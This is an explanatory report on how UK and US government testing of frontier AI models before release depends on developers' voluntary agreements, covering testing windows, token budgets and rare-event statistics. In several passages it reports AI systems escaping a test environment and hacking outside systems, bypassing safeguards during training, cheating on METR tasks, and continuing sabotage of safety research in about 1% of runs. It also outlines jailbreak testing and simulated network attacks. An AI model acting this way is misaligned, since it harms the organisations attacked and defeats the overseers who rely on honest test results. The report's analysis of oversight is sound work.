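# How government testing of AI models depends on developers' voluntary cooperation

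## What is government testing of AI models before release?

In government testing before release, a public body examines a new AI model while its developer, the company that trains it, is still deciding whether and how to release it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a longer name in autumn 2026, do most of this testing. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers control access to their models, and both institutes see unreleased ones because developers agree to show them.

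Which models count as frontier partly depends on judgement. In its first year, AISI looked for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide to ability. AISI acknowledges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this rule could miss other systems that pose a risk.

The main worry is misuse. A model that can repair software can also look for ways to break into it, and one that can tutor a chemistry student might help someone who wants a weapon. AISI gives priority to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological misuse because the harm could be especially large. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has nearly the same priorities, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

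Governments also worry about behaviour that the developer never intended. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent this. When AISI began in November 2023, the campaign group PauseAI welcomed tests before release but warned that some models could do damage while still inside the laboratory, Infosecurity Magazine reported. AISI has since come some way towards this view, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

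Developers also test their own models. AISI argues that a second, outside test is needed because a company has a stake in its own results, and because a government can bring information about weapons and hostile groups that the company lacks. Testing before release also gives the government some warning of what upcoming models can do.

### One test from start to finish

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a good example because an unusual amount of information about the test is public.

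A pre-release test starts when the developer offers testers access to a model. OpenAI, for example, gave AISI an earlier version of a model than the one it released to the public. Such a version may be a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training, and it may differ from what customers later get. The testing window is the time between the testers' first access and the release.

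Next, the two sides agree on what the testers will examine, which version of the model they will use, and how they will protect the model and their findings. A major question is whether to test with safeguards on. These are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. AISI ran this test with them off. Testing with safeguards on shows what the model will do for any user who asks, while testing with them off shows what it is able to do, which matters if someone later steals the model or gets around its protections.

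Then comes the testing. AISI has several methods, and they differ a good deal in cost and in what they can prove:

- Question sets are the cheapest. A model answers questions on, say, laboratory technique, and a second model marks the answers against a scheme that experts wrote. AISI says that nobody should draw strong claims from these alone.
- In agent tests the model gets tools and a goal, often a hidden piece of text (a "flag") that it must find inside a target computer system.
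- In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model, trying to get harmful help out of it and to defeat its safeguards.
- Human studies compare people who have the model with people who have only, for example, an internet search engine. They are slow, and AISI cannot run them for every danger.

Ideally, AISI runs these tests in tiers. The first tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If they turn up something worrying, a second tier with more manual work takes another one to two weeks, and the most thorough tier takes several weeks. Results in every tier depend heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails with poor tools may succeed with good ones, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

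AISI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra made news for a simulated attack on a network that AISI calls Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps without planting any route in. The model began on an attacker's machine, connected to the network but with no login for it. AISI told the model to recover the scrambled password (the "hash") of the chief administrator account in the research part of the network, and gave it no hints.

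GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five-hour figure in many headlines must describe one of the quicker runs. AISI had spent five months on the network, which was breached the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

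AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a human partner might have made the models even more effective. That seems right about the models' ability, but less clearly so about the danger to a real company. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the network's design, said nobody should read the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

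After the tests, the developer receives the findings and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra publicly about two weeks before AISI published its findings. The company said in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the release came with tighter safeguards against the riskier kinds of cyber help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted wider access. AISI's work may have influenced those measures a lot or not at all, but OpenAI made the decision.

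Publication is the last step, if it happens at all. AISI sent its findings to the Prime Minister before publishing them on 1 December 2026. The same day, the National Cyber Security Centre advised British organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. The model had already been on sale for two weeks when the public learned what it could do without its safeguards.

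### The two institutes

AISI grew out of a British government taskforce that began work in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government initially gave it a wide brief, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. On its website, AISI now describes its work in terms of risks to "national security and public safety", though this work still includes research on keeping AI systems under control.

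The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. The government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026.

The American body is much smaller and has had a more troubled history. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, created under an executive order from President Biden within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips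 "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The new mission put American competitiveness and foreign threats first. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. They included the spread of AI through the American economy and the rivalry with China, and none contained the word "safety".

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to MeriTalk. By then it had agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

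In late September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports. As a result, CAISI changed its name again, and by 12 October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is the same body that made agreements with the five developers under the name CAISI.

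The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report calls the centre "tiny" and notes that it has no permanent head. One director lost the job in April within days of starting, after White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already reported a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear political pressure on the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the President could bring it more money and influence, an understandable hope given its small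 budget.

About ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe AISI's early access as privileged. The other institutes generally get less access.

### Access, publication and the power to delay

News reports often confuse three things that a government tester might have. Access lets the tester run the model and study it. Authority to publish lets the tester tell the public what the tests found. Authority to delay lets the tester keep the model off the market until someone fixes a problem. A tester can have access without either kind of authority.

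CAISI's dozens of evaluations gave officials a view of unreleased models, but the public does not always see the results. In August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. NIST has since issued guidance under the CAISSI name on how developers should prepare for incidents during training, and its page for the centre also features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so testers need no permission to examine it after release. To test an unreleased American model, they depend on the company whose product they might criticise.

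Neither institute has the power to delay a model's release. AISI has no legal power even to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and depends on companies' goodwill. It has not asked to be a gatekeeper. It says it aims to help the industry develop good practice and is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

Part of the reason is scientific. AISI argued in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe, and this is still partly true. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, said in the fuller text of the Associated Press report in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes along the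 way. A tester who cannot certify that a model is safe may still find clear evidence that it is dangerous, but at present the developer who receives that evidence is free to release the model anyway.

A company that wants to sell a new drug must apply to a regulator for a licence. The regulator can refuse if it thinks the trial data too thin, and selling the drug anyway is illegal. Even if the company gets on well with the regulator's staff, it hands over its data under legal compulsion. When AI testing relies on voluntary cooperation, the tester makes a request, and the developer may agree, offer less than the tester wanted, or decline without legal penalty.

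AISI and CAISI have no power to refuse a licence. They also lack an inspection right, a legal power to demand access to a model, records or premises whether or not the developer agrees. AISI faces a further difficulty because most leading developers are based in the United States and governed by its law. American policy does now single out some models for special attention. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created the category of the covered frontier model, one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets. But in place of legal powers, the two institutes mostly have written agreements with developers. These are usually memoranda of understanding, which state what each side intends to do and normally create no duty that a court would enforce.

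## What do the agreements promise, and what do they leave to the developer?

Between November 2023 and September 2026, governments and AI companies announced pledges, memoranda and frameworks on testing frontier models. None requires a developer to hand over a model. Some are much more precise than others, but mostly only the vague ones are public.

### The summit pledges

The earliest promise dates from 2 November 2023, when ten companies and eleven governments (counting the European Union as one) agreed at the Bletchley Park summit that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models. The UK government published the text as *Safety Testing* (2023). It is a chair's statement, the host's summary of what the participants agreed, so no company signed anything.

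The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside bodies test models made in their own countries, before and after release. They also planned to share results with other countries where people would use the model, if they could do so securely. The companies acknowledged a responsibility to test their own models. The text does not commit them to give a model to any government, so it does not specify dates or versions either. The wording put each government in charge of its own developers, which suited the United States better than Britain, whose new institute would mostly be testing American models.

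Companies still decided whether their models were safe, because they chose whether to let anyone else examine them. A UK government press release overstated the change when it described the outcome as a move away from companies alone making that decision.

Developers may have made a firmer promise in private. According to Computer Weekly, four major developers agreed during the summit to open their systems to testing before deployment, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to do so. The published statement contains no such promise, and the companies may never have set a date, so it is hard to say whether any of them broke an agreement.

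At the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, the British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding set of promises. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, including China's Zhipu.ai. The commitments, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are explicitly voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below that level.

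On paper this is a strong promise, but the company both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Outside testers have only a small role. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments or other bodies those governments approve. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, so AISI has no special standing with an American developer.

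Companies must also explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in judging the risks. A company could say that no government tests its models and still keep this promise. If it later changes its approach, it must explain the change publicly, and the text provides for no other consequence.

### Agreements with the two institutes

An agreement between one tester and one developer can be more specific than a summit pledge. The US institute announced its first two on 29 August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both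 companies, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

NIST announced the memoranda but did not publish them. The announcement does not define a major model, set a minimum number of days for testing, or specify which version the testers get and whether they may publish their findings. The memoranda may settle some of this, but outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that gave the institute three days with a model, with all its safeguards on, would be keeping its agreement.

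AISI's arrangements in Britain have a similar basis. The British government has published broad memoranda with individual companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. These cover cooperation on AI in general, including its use in public services, and work with AISI is only one part. AISI and the developer settle the terms that matter most to a tester, such as the dates and the version of the model, in talks. If a developer stops cooperating, AISI can ask again but cannot compel it to resume. British access became disputed in 2026.

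On 5 May 2026 the American centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives more detail than the one from 2024. It says that evaluators from across government can take part, that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and that developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. All of this is useful to testers, but "frequently" describes what developers tend to do and does not commit any of them to keep doing it. As in 2024, NIST did not include the texts of the agreements in its announcement.

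CAISI also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, with terms that reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy programme. NIST has not explained what changed, but the episode shows how easily the terms can be revised. This time the government wanted new terms and the companies accepted them. A developer that wanted to offer less could also ask for new terms, or leave. The announcement mentions no notice period or penalty.

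The government's commitment is not very secure either, because no statute establishes CAISI. The Commerce Secretary designated it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Unless Congress legislates, a later secretary could give that role to another office or drop it, and the developers would have no agreement with any successor. A milder disruption began in June 2025, when the centre was renamed. It survived, but the change in political direction was enough to lead to the renegotiation of agreements less than two years old.

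### The executive order of 2 June 2026

CAISI's lack of a firm legal footing became more important in June 2026, when President Trump gave other agencies the leading roles in a new testing scheme. The scheme's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), consists of instructions to federal officials. It does not order developers to do anything, and it does not mention CAISI by name.

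The scheme has two parts. The first is a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials had 60 days to develop it and to choose the score or other threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, sets that threshold. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department is consulted on the scheme's design, through the director of NIST, but the NSA does not have to consult it about the threshold.

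The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category. This is a large gap because both institutes treat biological and chemical misuse as a priority. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements.

The second part is a voluntary framework that gives developers three options. They can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. And they can work with the government to select "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The text does not list the partners. A separate passage on access to cybersecurity tools mentions rural hospitals, community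 banks and local utilities.

The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner and that the rest get the model later. Accounts of the order differ over when the 30 days end. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes access for 30 days before deployment, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes access for up to 30 days before developers release models "more broadly". Many other reports say 30 days before public release.

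The two readings can differ by as much as the full preview period. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. On the order's wording, the government could have the model from 30 January, a month before the partners. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, government access would start on 2 March, a day after the partners received the model. The order has no separate rule for a developer that skips the partner stage, and in that case the two readings presumably give the same start date.

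Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government a covered model for two days is still within the order's terms, even if that allows little testing. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. In late May, the President was close to signing a version, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives, when he abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the final one. According to Morrison Foerster, the President withdrew the earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness.

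The final clause of the order's section on testing provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Preclearance would mean that a developer needs the government's permission before releasing a model. The clause stops officials from citing this section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not ban licensing in general. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president could replace the order with a different one.

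Some lawyers expect the scheme to influence developers even though it is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules, and suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says participation could become an industry norm.

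Developers also face political pressure. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described how the White House was shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A company that wants its goodwill might hesitate to decline, even though declining would be lawful and the order attaches no penalty to it.

### The August framework

Officials finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official told reporters on 3 August that it was final but gave no details of its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had seen a draft and commented on it. Three of the companies whose models the government most wanted to test therefore had a say in the terms, which may have been unavoidable in a scheme they were free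 to ignore.

The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, though many observers had expected to read it because the June order classified only the benchmark. The official responded that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

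Some of the contents leaked at once. People who had received briefings on the meetings described them to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk.
- Open-weight models are outside the scheme. The framework expressly avoids any restriction on them after release.
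- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

At the meetings, officials also encouraged companies to share versions of their models as close as possible to the ones they would release. It is unclear whether the document includes this request.

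If the leak is accurate, the definition now differs from the one in the order. It refers to national security risks in general, while the order mentions only cyber capabilities, but it exempts open models, which the order does not. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing it before release matters more. The administration may have had other reasons for the exemption. It was not trying to stop the spread of open models, and a scheme that seemed to threaten them would have had powerful opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was in Washington the week before to meet the President and the Commerce Secretary.

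Allied governments also had reason to want the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to requests for comment, and the European Union declined to comment. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the American framework would presumably give it a covered model only after the US review had begun, or even ended. If not, AISI would still have its own dealings with developers but no recognised place in the American scheme.

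Groups on both sides of the debate over regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what it contains (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Semafor also reported that some companies that had missed the briefings might not join because they did not know enough about what they would be joining.

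The case for publishing the framework seems strong to anyone who wants a voluntary scheme to work. There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, but that reason does not apply to the rules on confidentiality or on how long the government keeps a model. Because the scheme has no penalties, public criticism is one of the few things that might discourage a company from giving officials less than it promised, and people cannot criticise a company for breaking terms they have never seen.

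Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the White House's framework for testing AI models to be published. Stan also points out that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few days later, the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that had filed a freedom of information request and a lawsuit. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in his post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework "very partly" and that almost nobody knew what it contained.

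### The White House Accord and private evaluators

The next voluntary promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public, one-page document that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI). Meta and Nvidia are not among the five companies with CAISI agreements. Microsoft is, but it did not sign the Accord.

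Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers in the Accord. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and makes sure that any problems are fixed.

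The first layer covers training, so in principle it could catch dangers that a test just before release would miss. But the Accord gives the government no access to any model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company finds its own auditor, who reports to the board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move away from the June order, under which the government itself would examine models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord adds no regulatory requirements.

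The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism either. The President called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it might still face action under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it could take an interest in a false public claim about safety audits. Any such case would depend on consumer law, with the Accord serving at most as evidence.

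The companies have agreed to some dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the White House announced targets after the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should meet minimum internal standards, and its board committee should aim to have met to review compliance. The dates make the Accord an improvement on the summit pledges, because a reporter can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor and who it is. It will be much harder to tell how good the auditor is if the reports stay with the board.

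Some developers have also promised to host embedded evaluators, specialists from private organisations who work inside the company. They could see a model long before any government tester does, and might notice problems that appear only during training. But this arrangement is voluntary too. The developer invites the evaluators and can end their stay, and AISI or CAISI will learn what they found only if someone agrees to tell them.

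### Who decides

Developers probably have to share more control with governments over publication than over any other point an agreement could settle. AISI was able to publish its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. In the United States, the testers do not seem to decide alone what to publish. In June 2026 Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a White House directive to CAISI about its public reports, which may help explain why some of them stopped. The June order also allows for nondisclosure rules for covered frontier models, and these could keep the findings secret even if the testers wanted to publish them.

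The table shows who has the final say on each point. Where the full terms are secret, its entries are based on official announcements, leaks and what the institutes have done.

| Point | Agreements with AISI and CAISI | June 2026 order and August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | The developer chooses which models to offer. The original US memoranda referred to "major new models". | The NSA director decides, using a classified threshold. The developer chooses whether to bring a model forward. |
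| When access starts | The developer and the institute agree on a date. No announcement gives a minimum period. | The developer chooses a date, up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. |
| What the testers get | The developer decides, after talks with the testers. CAISI frequently gets versions with reduced or removed safeguards. | The developer decides. Officials have encouraged versions close to release. |
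| Who may publish | AISI publishes some findings. CAISI has done so too, but the White House has intervened. The detailed terms are secret. | The government controls the classified benchmark results. Nondisclosure rules cover access to the models. |
| Whether release waits | The developer decides. | The developer decides. The order authorises no preclearance. |

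## How long do testers get, and what does a short window cost?

No announced agreement sets a minimum testing window, so outsiders learn how long a test lasted only if the developer or the testers publish it. The published figures below range from less than a week to a little over a month.

### Published testing windows

Most of these figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's cards, that AISI and Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, which was released earlier that year.

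OpenAI has sometimes given testers more time. METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can finish on their own, got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations began testing the safeguards of GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, 36 days after they started. But at the US government's request, OpenAI had begun with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, so those partners probably already had the models for some of the 36 days.

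Other accounts of recent tests leave out how long testers had. OpenAI's card describes several rounds of work by AISI on GPT-5.6's safeguards but gives no dates. METR (2026) lists the versions of Sol that it received but not how long it had them. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* gives no start date or length for the test.

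| Model | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | AISI | No figure given | The Indian Express |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Four private red-teaming organisations | More than a month, partly during a limited preview | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | AISI | Several rounds, no dates given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | No figure given | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
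| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |

The only figure here for a government institute is the shortest. A handful of cases cannot establish an average, especially when developers and testers choose which windows to publish. Still, Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside testers in general continued to get days rather than weeks. A likely reason, given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), is that developers have considerable influence over the timing of outside assessments.

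Outside investigators had little time even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Since this was not a pre-release test, it suggests that launch deadlines are not the only cause of short windows.

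The European Union has come closest to setting a minimum testing period. According to Charnock and colleagues, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The word "most" leaves a developer some room to argue that its own case is an exception.

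The European minimum of 20 business days is four weeks. METR's time with GPT-5 just reached that length, and AISI had less than a quarter of it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 30-day maximum in the American order of June 2026 contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it is about the same as the European minimum.

### What testers do with the time

Testers who get a week with a model may spend longer than that on the whole test. AISI says it designs and reviews its tests, and even drafts the report, before it gets access, so that it can start at once. The final prompts, the tool set-up and the attempts to get round safeguards have to wait because they depend on the particular model.

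A short window limits this later work most. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. These testers usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build software suited to the model or rerun a failed test. This argument assumes that the number of staff stays the same. A bigger team could make up for some of the lost time, but not where each step depends on the result of the one before. Less than a week allows time for little beyond the automated tests, based on AISI's timings.

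METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why someone has to check the results. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

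More time might not have made the measurement reliable, since METR's tasks are unreliable for very long time horizons. But METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a team with several weeks to spare could have rewritten the instructions and run the tasks again.

Testing safeguards takes time because testers have to test again after the developer makes changes. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which are techniques that get a model to help with many different forbidden requests. It found some for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, so AISI would have learned that the safeguards could be bypassed even in a very short window. It took longer to report a jailbreak, wait for OpenAI to change the system and attack it again. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported,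 but AISI still expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

In OpenAI's internal testing, its best automated universal jailbreak let an attacker solve 10% of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity problems. That figure fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes. This is good evidence that OpenAI blocked that attack, but much weaker evidence that it would block a new one. If outside testers get only one round, the developer has to judge for itself whether it fixed the problems they found.

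### The effect of token budgets

Testers also limit how much work a model may do on each attempt, usually by capping the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it can read and write. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the limit for a standard set of cyber tasks is 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what the models can do.

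AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens itself, so a longer testing window would not remove it. Using the same limit for every model makes results comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on whole networks, and thinks performance would probably still improve with more.

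A small token budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models much bigger budgets than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens but might reach 30% at 50 million. A government that saw only the lower figure could be reassured and miss a reason to act.

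The AISI paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern for seven models in two simulated networks. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no special technical skill to get these gains, so an attacker with patience and a modest amount of money could get them too.

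All of this evidence comes from cyber tasks, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for biology. AISI notes that METR's results suggest it may not hold for all software engineering. For cyber tests, though, the case for large token budgets is strong because a single run is cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The total becomes high when testers repeat many tasks many times.

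### How many runs it takes to see a rare event

Testers need to repeat each task because a model can behave differently each time. Suppose it does something harmful in a share *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent of each other, the chance that the behaviour never appears in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a harmful act occurs in 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs has about a 61% chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰), and a test of 300 runs has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰). If the act occurs in 0.1% of runs, testers need about 3,000 runs to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%. Even when 50 runs produce no harmful act, the true rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

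Rates this low occur in real tests. AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no confirmed case when the model started from an ordinary task. AISI then placed the model in situations where sabotage had already begun, and it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. At that rate, a model that met a million such situations would continue the sabotage about 10,000 times.

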